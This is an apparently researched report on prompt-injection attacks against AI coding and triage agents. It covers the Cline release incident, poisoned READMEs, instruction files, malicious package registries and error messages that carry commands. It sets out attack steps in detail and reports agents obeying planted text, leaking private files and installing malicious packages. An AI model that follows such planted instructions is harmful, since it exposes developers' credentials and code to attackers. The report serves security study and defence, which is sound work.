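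Microsoft also advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. However, a reviewer who reads the changes on the normal web page will not see the hidden comment. Checking first would help more with General Analysis's ticket, where the passage was addressed to the assistant, than with Tenet's error report, which resembled routine advice.

Manifold tested only the version of the server that runs on a developer's own machine. It told The Hacker News that the cause is in the server's code, which suggests that Microsoft's hosted version has the same gap. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the hosted server generally available in August. Claude Code, one of the two agents in Manifold's test, could not yet connect to it.

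### The writer's rights and the reader's

An attacker gains whatever the assistant can do that the attacker can't. This gain was large in all three demonstrations, though the attackers started from different positions.

| | Supabase ticket | Sentry error report | Azure DevOps pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | A customer | Anyone who copied a public key | A contributor to one project |
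| What could the writer already do? | File a ticket and read the replies | File reports, but not read them | Propose changes and read comments in that project |
| What could the assistant do? | Read and change rows belonging to any customer | Run commands with the developer's privileges | Act in every project open to the reviewer |
| How could data leave? | Text written back into the ticket | A connection made by the attacker's package | A comment on the pull request |
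| Where did it work? | A test database | More than 100 organisations, according to Tenet | Manifold's own test set-up |

The Azure DevOps attacker starts with the most access. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* notes that access to a single project is enough, but an outsider would still have to get it. The pull request also names the account that opened it. If the reviewer has no more access than the contributor, the attack reveals nothing new. Manifold considers that case unusual because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check.

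Almost any developer is a useful target for an anonymous attacker who files a Sentry report. The attacker starts without a GitHub token or a cloud key, and even a junior employee's machine may hold one.

Companies can give the assistant less access while it handles a stranger's text. The Hacker News recommends that reviewers on Azure DevOps use a token that covers only the project under review, which would stop the agent from fetching the confidential page from the other project. Supabase was planning an MCP server that would use a customer's existing row-level rules. If the assistant opened each ticket with the rights of the customer who wrote it, the request for the token table would fail. But a developer who wants an overview of all the tickets needs an account that can read them all, and any of them may contain instructions.

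Giving the agent only the rights of the person who filed the report doesn't work for Sentry, because that person has no right to read or change anything, and the agent needs those rights to repair the code. The developer can still limit the damage by running the agent on a machine that holds none of her cloud keys or other credentials.

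## The Cline incident: an issue-triage agent and a software release

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorized new version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. Users and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline replaced it. The attacker most likely got in through a triage agent that answered issues on Cline's GitHub page. That agent ran on a temporary computer that held none of the credentials for releasing Cline, so keeping valuable credentials off the agent's machine was probably not enough to prevent the attack.

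Cline is a coding agent that developers use as an extension for their code editor or as a command-line program installed from npm. Its maintainers triaged issues with a different agent, Anthropic's Claude, which they ran through the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's add-on for automated jobs on GitHub.

### Builds, caches and publishing tokens

Many software projects use continuous integration (CI), which automatically tests and builds the software as developers change it. GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions. A project stores files called workflows. Each workflow names an event, such as a new issue or a certain time of night, and lists the steps to run when it occurs. GitHub runs the steps on a fresh computer, called a runner, and then discards it. The owners can give each workflow its own passwords and keys, called secrets.

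Each job starts on an empty runner, so without a cache it would have to download all the project's dependencies again. A cache saves these files under a name, or key, so that later jobs can copy them back. GitHub's *Caching dependencies to speed up workflows* recommends caches for files that don't change often between runs. A job that finds a matching key uses whatever files are stored under it.

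To release a new version on npm, a developer or a workflow needs a credential that npm accepts for that package. Traditionally this is a publishing token, which works from any computer until somebody revokes it. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) describes how attackers have repeatedly stolen long-lived tokens and used them to publish malicious versions. npm also offers "trusted publishing", which gives a particular workflow a token that soon expires, so a thief has little time to use it. Releases made this way also carry a signed record of the workflow and source code that produced them.

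### From an issue title to the release tokens

Cline's maintainers added the triage workflow, which started Claude whenever someone opened an issue, on 21 December 2025. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), confirms that any GitHub user could start the agent this way and that the agent could run shell commands. The prompt included the issue's title, so a stranger's words reached the model in the middle of the maintainers' instructions.

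The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the project's code and write to issues, but not change the code. According to Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), the only secret directly exposed to it was the API key Cline used for Claude. A maintainer who looked only at these permissions could have concluded that a hijacked agent would do little worse than post strange replies and run up Cline's Claude bill.

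Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could use this workflow to reach the release tokens. The attacker opens an issue whose title resembles an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package before continuing. An npm package can contain a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code runs before the agent can inspect it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the package's address can appear to belong to Cline's own project, because GitHub makes material in a stranger's copy of a project available through the original project's address.

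The attacker's code then alters the cache, which is shared by all workflows that run on a project's main branch. Cline's nightly release workflow kept its dependencies there. The triage workflow couldn't overwrite or delete existing entries, but GitHub removes the least recently used ones once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. Since 20 November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. The attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub removes the genuine dependencies, and then save altered ones under the same key.

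At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow would restore the altered files and run the attacker's code. It had the publishing tokens for npm and two editor extension marketplaces.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Clinejection*, attributes the weakness to the two workflows using the same cache key. Khan and Rizwan both explain that the attack didn't require the triage workflow to use caching, since any code running in it could choose its own keys. Renaming the keys would therefore not have protected Cline.

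The stolen tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both. Cline's ordinary release workflow was better protected, since it didn't use the cache and a maintainer had to approve each release. But anyone with a stolen token could bypass that workflow and publish from any computer.

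### What Khan tested

Khan tried the planted title on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. In an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

For the rest of the route, Khan relied on Cline's workflow files and on how GitHub's cache behaves. He had already published Cacheract, a tool that automates the cache attack, and had used the technique successfully in reports to other projects. This is good evidence that the attack was possible, and Rizwan describes the same steps. But Khan did not take Cline's tokens, so his tests can't show how somebody else got one.

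### Five weeks without a reply

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, sent Cline's chief executive a direct message on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only what looked like an automated reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes. The company later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

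Somebody else had apparently found the weakness too. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched public archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An unknown account, whose name imitated GitHub's own automation, had opened it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The original title closely followed the planted text Khan had used in his tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy had been public "until recently", so whoever opened the issue probably found the method there.

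Khan also noticed in Cline's records that the nightly release workflow had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract. On 10 February, the day after his disclosure, he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. He forwarded the claim to Cline.

These traces all fit Khan's route, and Bargury says with "high confidence" that the owner of the unknown account took the credentials. But he could not recover the code that the planted issue would have run. He also dates the theft to the minute the issue appeared, shortly before 4 a.m. UTC, but on Khan's route the thief would have had to wait for the next nightly release, about 22 hours later.

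SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Rizwan confirms that the triage workflow was vulnerable and that a third party used a compromised npm token. He describes how an attacker could have used the workflow to get the token, but offers no log or other record of anyone doing so. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the workflow by then, so if the token leaked through it, it must have leaked earlier.

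### Why the token still worked

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on npm's page for the organization's tokens, which showed none even though the exposed one was still active. When Khan passed on the anonymous claim, Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. After the unauthorized release, it admitted that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

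Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, found from npm's public records that Cline already used trusted publishing by the time of the attack. But Cline had apparently also not followed npm's recommendation to turn off publishing with traditional tokens, which would have made the old token useless even though nobody had deleted it.

### Version 2.3.0

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the CLI. Cline compared it with the previous release and found only two changes: a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and use files on its owner's computer. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the unauthorized one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after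 it appeared.

The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity. CI systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received OpenClaw. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication because it came from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed record that earlier releases had. Anyone installing Cline could have made the same check, but few people examine such records by hand.

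Security companies disagree about the danger OpenClaw posed. Likhith describes it as a lasting foothold for an attacker, because it runs a background service that survives restarts. Plate says that this installation neither set up nor started the service, and he compares the release to a prank. His account is probably the better guide to the harm done, since it covers what version 2.3.0 did rather than everything OpenClaw can do. Rizwan also reports that nobody accessed or removed user data.

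The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, based on the harmless program that users received. Bargury disputes this rating because of the access the intruder had. SafeDep notes that the same script could have installed a program that steals credentials. The intruder could have done even more damage with the marketplace tokens, because Cline's editor extension had more than five million installations and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline checked every release since 21 December on all its distribution channels and found no other unauthorized version.

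### What Cline changed

Cline removed AI triage from its repository. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. Cline also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. When staff replace a credential, they must test that the old one no longer works. Cline was setting deadlines for responding to security reports and working with outside firms to audit its CI.

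Most of these changes have nothing to do with AI. Without the shared cache, a hijacked triage agent could still have run the attacker's code, but it could not have reached the release tokens. Khan also advised Cline to publish nightly versions under separate names with separate credentials, but Rizwan doesn't list this among the changes. That advice still matters for the extension marketplaces, where one token covers everything a publisher releases.

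Rizwan concludes that giving a language model a shell in CI while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This slightly overstates the case, because a model will refuse some requests, although the model in Khan's tests refused none.

### Similar workflows elsewhere

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own sample triage workflow lets any GitHub user start the agent, as Cline's did, and doesn't restrict the agent's tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports a related weakness in one of GitHub's official starter templates and in Google's sample triage workflow. These two workflows put text from issues into the prompt and insert the model's answer into a later script or command. A planted instruction can therefore do damage through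 the text of the answer, even if the model has no shell access.

The problem extended beyond triage. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes "Comment and Control", an April 2026 disclosure that researchers had taken over three vendors' GitHub agents through text in issues, comments and pull requests.

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mentioned the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mentioned Google's. These counts don't show how many of the workflows a stranger can start, or how many give the agent shell access.

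### GitInject: attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test such workflows under real conditions. It creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits an issue or pull request containing planted text and lets GitHub run the agent. It then checks the result and deletes the repository.

Most earlier tests simulated the agent's tools, which can produce wrong results. The researchers compared simulation with real runs on GitHub for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen succeeded on GitHub, and AgentDojo, one of the simulated tests, missed ten of those. In several cases the simulation lacked a file that real runners have. GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto a runner also saves an access token there by default, and an agent that can read files can find it.

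The researchers ran eleven attacks against workflows from four providers. In each attack, they tried to steal credentials, get a harmful change past a reviewing agent, list private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 pairings. They ran each pairing five times with each model. The table lists an attack as successful if it worked with at least one model.

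| Agent | Instruction file added by a pull request | Text of an issue or pull request | Running up the bill | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 7 |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Cline CLI (Cline) | Not tested | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

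The last row concerns Cline's own coding agent running on OpenAI models, not the Claude agent that triaged Cline's issues. The rows are a poor basis for ranking the providers because the attacks, models and permissions differed. For Gemini, the researchers replaced the default trigger with one that gives the workflow access to its secrets even when an outsider submits the pull request. Google's documentation for this option includes a security warning.

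Instruction files were the most reliable method of attack. Coding agents load files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as guidance from the project's owners. In the tested workflows, a stranger could add one to a pull request, and the agent reviewing that pull request would load the file before any maintainer had accepted it. In one test, the researchers planted a weakness in a certain kind of security code. Claude reported the weakness when there was no instruction file, but missed it when the file included a statement that a separate team checked that kind of code.

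Seven of the nine models followed the instruction files. Only three followed any instruction in the text of an issue or pull request, excluding the attack on the owner's bill. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their makers, resisted the files as well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, so a maintainer can't assume that a newer model will solve the problem.

Anthropic's sample triage workflow is the closest match to Cline's, and both attacks on it failed with all three Claude models. This doesn't contradict Khan's result. GitInject's planted issues contained instructions to post a token or a list of private repositories in public, while Khan's title contained only a request for a routine installation. Khan also used Claude Opus 4.5, which GitInject did not test. The researchers calculate that five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%, so they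 are weak evidence of safety.

The researchers also repeated the nine pull-request attacks under different configurations. All nine worked when there were no extra defences. Configuring GitHub's copying step not to save its token stopped three of them, and the agents still completed all five of the ordinary review tasks used for comparison. Restricting the agent's tools stopped four attacks but also prevented one ordinary task. The four attacks that misled a reviewer still worked after either change, because they needed neither a token nor a shell.

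Refusing to run the agent for outsiders was the only measure that stopped all nine. It would have protected Cline too, but most people who report faults in a public project are outsiders, and the triage agent's job was to answer them.

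## Coding agents that follow a dependency's README

In the Cline incident, a stranger opened an issue and the project's own agent read it. A developer can also bring a stranger's text to her agent herself, by downloading a package and asking the agent to install it. Suppose the furniture shop's developer wants to show delivery areas on a map, so she finds a free mapping package and tells her coding agent to follow the steps in its README. If one step is to copy a private file to someone else's server, the agent may do it because she told it to follow the steps.

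In tests of this attack published in March 2026, Kao, Li and colleagues (*You Told Me to Do It*) found that an agent sent the private file away in up to 85% of attempts. The agent ran on a model from early 2025, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Studies of newer agents report lower rates of theft, but some still follow a harmful README every time when the harm is less obvious.

### A document made of instructions

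An agent doesn't need to follow instructions in a web page it summarizes or a ticket it answers, so a model or filter can treat them as out of place. The setup section of a README, however, consists of instructions, and ordinary ones include downloading files, running commands and contacting servers. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes test tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a README step by step. An agent that ignored every instruction in the file would avoid the planted ones but couldn't complete the task.

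Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill-Inject* why the usual defences are weaker for skills, which are folders of instructions that users install to teach an agent a new kind of work. Spotlighting, classifiers and training a model to ignore planted instructions all assume that outside text shouldn't contain instructions, but a skill is made of them, so the defender has to find a bad instruction among good ones. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the format doesn't define a boundary between instructions and data, so an attacker doesn't have to break one. The same reasoning applies to the setup section of a README.

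An instruction's wording may not reveal whether it is harmful. In one test by Schmotz and colleagues, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to back up each finished document to a central server. That is sensible if the company runs the server, but an attacker who runs it could use the same instruction to steal documents. The researchers gave agents a company policy that either approved or prohibited such backups, so following the instruction was correct under one policy and a security failure under the other. A developer who tries out an unfamiliar package has probably not given her agent a policy that covers the package's servers.

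The purpose of the task gives an agent one clue that a README step doesn't belong. Installing a mapping package shouldn't require a private file from the developer's computer. A person following the steps by hand would probably stop at one that required such a file, and Kao and colleagues tested whether an agent would too.

### How the test worked

Kao and colleagues built ReadSecBench from 500 real GitHub READMEs, 100 each for projects in Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. Every project had at least ten stars. One person added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked that it looked plausible there.

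They assumed that the attacker could change text but had no access to the victim's computer. The attacker could publish and promote a new project, or propose a documentation change to a popular one and hope that reviewers miss the added step. Bouras and colleagues treat READMEs as untrusted for a similar reason, since any contributor to a project can modify them.

The main tests ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer through its screen and command line. The researchers probably did much of the work in 2025, since the paper's references list the web pages for OpenAI's and Google's models as last opened in July of that year. They could not test coding agents built into editors, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, because of limits on automated access.

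For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 of the 500 READMEs at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results. They counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server, which they ran themselves. If the agent uploaded the wrong file or a placeholder, the attack had failed. This strict measure makes the main results more reliable than those of tests that only record what an agent tried to do.

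### Phrasing, links and the kind of action

The researchers varied the phrasing of the instruction, its distance from the README and the kind of action it requested.

Plain commands worked best. When the instruction was phrased as a suggestion, the agent refused more often and, according to its logs, tended to skip the step as optional. Requests presented as a team's habit or a company's policy fell in between. Setup guides normally use plain commands, so this wording may stand out least. Kao and colleagues used plain commands in the experiments that followed, so the later figures come from the most effective wording.

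An attacker can also put the instruction in another file and link to it from the README. The agent followed such links without asking. In the larger runs, an instruction one or two links away succeeded more often than one in the README itself, and the success rate then fell as the chain grew longer.

Kao and colleagues compared instructions to run shell commands, take steps in an application such as an online storage service, and send messages to a person. Shell commands and application steps had similar success rates. Requests to email the file succeeded much less often, and the agent refused many of them outright. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to be careful with email but didn't recognize the same risk in a file transfer.

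A smaller experiment combined links with actions. The table gives the number of successes in seven attempts.

| Requested action | In the README | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file to a server by command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Upload it through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Email it to someone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

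With seven attempts per cell, a difference of one or two means little. The gap between email and the other actions is much clearer: email succeeded in 8 of 42 attempts, compared with 31 for uploads and 34 for copying. Some cells reach seven out of seven, so the 85% maximum presumably comes from the larger runs. The planted text could also include steps to remove the traces, such as deleting the uploaded copy, and the agent often carried these out.

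Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow documentation links no more than one level deep. According to their results, this would block the longer chains of links, which already worked less well, but leave two of the most effective positions open to the attacker.

The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference. The instruction also worked when it was a small part of the README. With shell commands, it succeeded in about 86% of attempts when it made up 5% of the text and 71% when it made up 90%. These rates again look like six and five successes out of seven, so they aren't evidence that shorter insertions work better.

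### Other models and other agents

Kao and colleagues separately tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-oss-20b, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model 150 READMEs in a simulated environment with a set of functions, some of which would leak private data. The models called a leaking function in 46% to 79% of cases.

These rates aren't comparable with the 85%, because any call to a leaking function counted as a success and no file had to leave a computer. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) shows that such scoring can inflate success rates. On the same recorded runs, a scorer that counted every use of the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7%, while one that also checked what the agent had done with the tool gave 1.2%. The simulation by Kao and colleagues may overstate success in the same way, but it is still useful evidence that the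 weakness wasn't confined to one company's models.

Kao and colleagues also tried OpenDevin, OpenManus and Browser Use, but only Claude Computer Use completed the theft. OpenDevin found the private file and ran a correct command to copy it out, but the command failed because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing connections. They call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". That description fits the model, which had obeyed the attacker, but blocking such connections is one purpose of a sandbox, and it would have kept the developer's file private.

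### Fifteen readers who noticed nothing

To test whether people would notice the added instructions, Kao and colleagues recruited 15 participants aged 23 to 30 from a European university. Most had technical backgrounds, and all had used READMEs before. The researchers gave each participant three files and asked them to point out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing.

Nobody identified a planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In 24 reviews, the participant didn't comment on the planted text, and in 18 the participant objected only to grammar or awkward phrasing. In the other three, the participant expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate but didn't identify the instruction.

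Kao and colleagues avoided mentioning security because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading. The result is therefore relevant to a maintainer who skims a documentation change for clarity. It doesn't show how well a security reviewer would do, and the researchers acknowledge that professional developers and security engineers might perform differently. The participants also weren't installing the software, and someone about to send her own file to an unfamiliar server has more reason to think about that step than someone editing its description.

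### Detectors: false alarms and missed links

Kao and colleagues then tested 18 automatic detectors. Twelve were scanners from Protect AI's LLM Guard toolkit, and six were language models asked whether a README was safe. Each detector checked ordinary READMEs, READMEs with a planted instruction, and READMEs with the instruction behind a link. Eight of the scanners detected no attacks. The table shows how often the other ten detectors raised an alarm.

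| Detector | Ordinary README (false alarm) | Instruction in the README | Instruction behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (personal details) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (program code) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (listed words) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
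| OpenAI o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The scanners with high detection rates were useless because they flagged nearly everything. BanCode looks for code, which most setup guides contain, and BanSubstrings used a list that included "test", "hello" and "private". These settings were a poor match for READMEs, so the test is weak evidence of what better rules could achieve. The PromptInjection scanner was built for this type of attack, but it flagged harmless and harmful files equally often.

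Kao and colleagues conclude that neither rules nor models detect the attack reliably without too many false alarms. But their figures suggest that the problem for models is linked instructions. GPT-4o and o3 missed most of these, although they caught 90% of the instructions in the README itself and raised no false alarms. A detector that receives only the README can't check text on another page, so it would have to run again for every page the agent opens.

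The researchers also gave the models very little guidance, only a one-sentence question asking whether the file was safe, and they describe the results as a lower bound. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only ten files of each kind. A detector that raises no false alarms on ten safe files could still flag about 25% of safe files overall, which would be too many for daily use.

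Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized only 30% of the planted instructions, even when the researchers asked it directly whether the file was safe. The same model ran the agent in the main tests, so its focus on the installation doesn't fully explain why it followed the instructions there.

### What the 85% measures

The 85% success rate is for the attacker's best case. The README already contained the planted instruction, the agent could read the private file on the computer and had an open internet connection, and nobody had to approve the transfer. A real attack fails if any of these conditions is missing, and the figure doesn't measure how many real READMEs contain such instructions.

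But some of the conditions are common. A developer's computer usually holds something worth stealing, and installing software normally requires an internet connection. Whether the approval step is on depends more on the developer, who may switch it off to save time.

The model's age is a bigger reason for caution. Later studies tested newer models with related attacks, but they used different files, tasks and harms, so a lower rate can't be attributed to better models alone.

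*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks in October 2026, with instructions planted in READMEs and several other kinds of place. The planted instructions succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average doesn't represent current agents, because the models included much older ones such as GPT-3.5 alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wide range suggests that obedience depends heavily on the model.

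*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harmful instruction in a static debugging file succeeded 8.9% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These low rates don't show what either model would do with a README, because a debugging file is less authoritative than a setup guide and the requested actions were different.

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for both task and harm. The researchers altered 20 real projects so that an agent working on them might send a secret to an outside server, and they counted a leak only if the secret arrived. When the task was to install the project, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 leaked the secret in 24.9% of about 480 runs. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the combinations tested. However, the harmful code was in the projects' configuration and test files,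 so the agent had to run a file rather than follow a written instruction.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the risk of a leak depended heavily on what the developer asked for. Codex leaked the secret in 45.5% of runs when asked to run the project's tests, compared with 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. During installation, the agent sometimes examined the configuration file and noticed the harmful part. When it had to run the tests, it treated the test files as tools for the task and rarely questioned them. Adding security rules led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the agent gave its warning after the secret had leaked.

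### Newer agents and a less obvious harm

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) revisited setup documentation in July 2026 with much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Most of their planted steps changed which package the agent installed or where it came from, and none asked for a private file.

Python developers normally download packages from PyPI, a public registry. A README can add another registry to the installation command, and companies often do this for their internal packages. In one test, the README added a registry at an unfamiliar web address, and that registry offered a malicious package. The researchers' only instructions to each agent were to read the project's files, install everything and check that the project worked. They tested nine combinations of model and harness, ten times each.

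Six of the nine combinations of coding agent and model installed the malicious package in all ten runs, including Codex with GPT-5.5. The other three caught it every time before installing anything. Two of them used Opus 4.8, and the third used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 missed the attack in all ten runs with Claude Code.

When the extra registry appeared to be on the developer's own computer, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all ten runs with Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. In the runs where it caught the attack, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's better result to its pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. They attribute Copilot CLI's better result with the unfamiliar web address to its security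 instructions.

In ten further runs with the local registry, Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package every time. When the researchers then asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, it identified the package in all ten runs, but the package's code had already executed. This supports the idea that the setup task itself keeps a model from questioning the steps.

These studies suggest that newer agents are better at refusing an explicit request to send out a private file, although nobody has shown this with the original ReadSecBench files. An instruction to add an extra package registry is harder to recognize as an attack because many legitimate projects use one.

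### ImportSnare: a bad recommendation

Altered documentation can also do harm when the assistant only writes code and can't run or install anything. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) studied assistants that search a collection of documentation before answering a programming question. The system adds the best matches to the model's context, and the model uses them to write its code.

The attacker in this study can add documents to the collection but can't change the existing ones. That is realistic if the collection's owner gathers pages automatically from public sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. The attacker also publishes a malicious package under a name like "matplotlib_safe", which resembles matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The attacker wants the assistant to recommend this package to a developer, who then installs it.

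Ye and colleagues add two things to a genuine document. One is a sequence of characters chosen to raise the document in search results for likely questions. The other is a recommendation for the attacker's package, disguised as a harmless comment in the example code. Both are necessary because the assistant has to find the document before the recommendation can influence it.

Without altered documents, the models used a few familiar packages. The researchers gave two models the start of a line of code that loads a machine-learning package and had them complete it 100 times. DeepSeek-v3 used the same well-known package every time, and GPT-4o used it 98 times. An attacker who only publishes a malicious package can therefore expect models to recommend it rarely.

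The altered documents overcame this habit more than half the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. The attack could still succeed when the altered documents made up only 0.01% of the collection, because the assistant reads only the few documents that rank highest for a question.

This is milder than a stolen file, since nothing happens until the developer installs the package and runs the code. She could look up the name first and find that the official package is called something else. Ye and colleagues assume she doesn't know the official name and doesn't check, which is more likely if she is a beginner or is using an unfamiliar library.

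A coding agent that installs packages itself removes this last check by a person. The agents Bagmar and Saraf tested corrected obvious misspellings of package names in almost every run, but plausible variants were harder to catch. When a README listed a variant such as "azurecore" instead of "azure-core", Cursor's agent tried to install the wrong name in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus 4.8 never did. A name like "matplotlib_safe" may be even harder to catch because it contains no spelling mistake.

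## Dependencies that reach the agent through error messages and instruction files

When a coding agent runs a package, the package's code can print error messages and write files, and the agent reads these as well as the README. A developer who checks only the README beforehand won't see this later text. Two demonstrations published in 2026 used these routes, one against Claude Code and the other against Codex.

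### An error message with a repair step

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a test by 0DIN, Mozilla's network for investigating security flaws in AI. They made a GitHub project that looked like a software deployment tool. Its setup notes listed two steps: install the requirements, then run an initialization command once.

In 0DIN's test, a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the requirements and tried the program, which stopped with an error message that included the initialization command. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script in the project. The script looked up a text entry that the attacker controlled in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and ran whatever the entry contained. This opened a connection through which the attacker could type commands on the developer's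 computer with her privileges, while her screen showed two routine status lines.

Tenet's false Sentry reports also contained repair advice, but for failures that had never happened, whereas 0DIN's program actually fails and the command is the documented next step. An agent that refused to act on error messages would be of little use for setting up software. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. 0DIN's error message does so by giving the agent an ordinary reason to take a routine setup step.

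A scanner that searches the project's files can't find the attacker's command, because the command isn't in them. A network monitor records only a name lookup, which computers do constantly. Claude Code could evaluate the initialization command, but it never received the text the script fetched. The attacker can also change that text at any time, so a project that was harmless when a reviewer tested it could be harmful a week later.

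Hall and Engelbrecht claim that no scanner would catch the attack and no human reviewer would see it. This is true of the final command but not of the script, which is in the project and runs text from the internet without checking it. A careful reviewer would object to that whatever the text contained, and a scanner could have a rule against it. Hall and Engelbrecht also don't say how many times they ran the test, so their result is evidence that the attack can work but not of how often it would.

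Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports a recommendation that agents show the developer what a setup command will actually run, rather than judge only the command's literal text. If the command fetches text to run, the agent would have to run the same copy it displayed, because the attacker could change the text between two lookups.

### Why agents give instruction files more weight

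An error message reaches the agent as tool output, which a cautious model has some reason to doubt, whereas an instruction file such as AGENTS.md reaches it as guidance from the project's owner. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before doing any work. It starts with the developer's general file, then adds any it finds between the top of the project and the current folder. The file nearest the current folder comes last in the prompt and overrides the earlier ones.

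Teams use instruction files to specify, for example, which tests to run after a change, so an agent that treated the files only as information would do its job badly. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them loaded such files from the project's folder into the prompt, seven without notifying the user.

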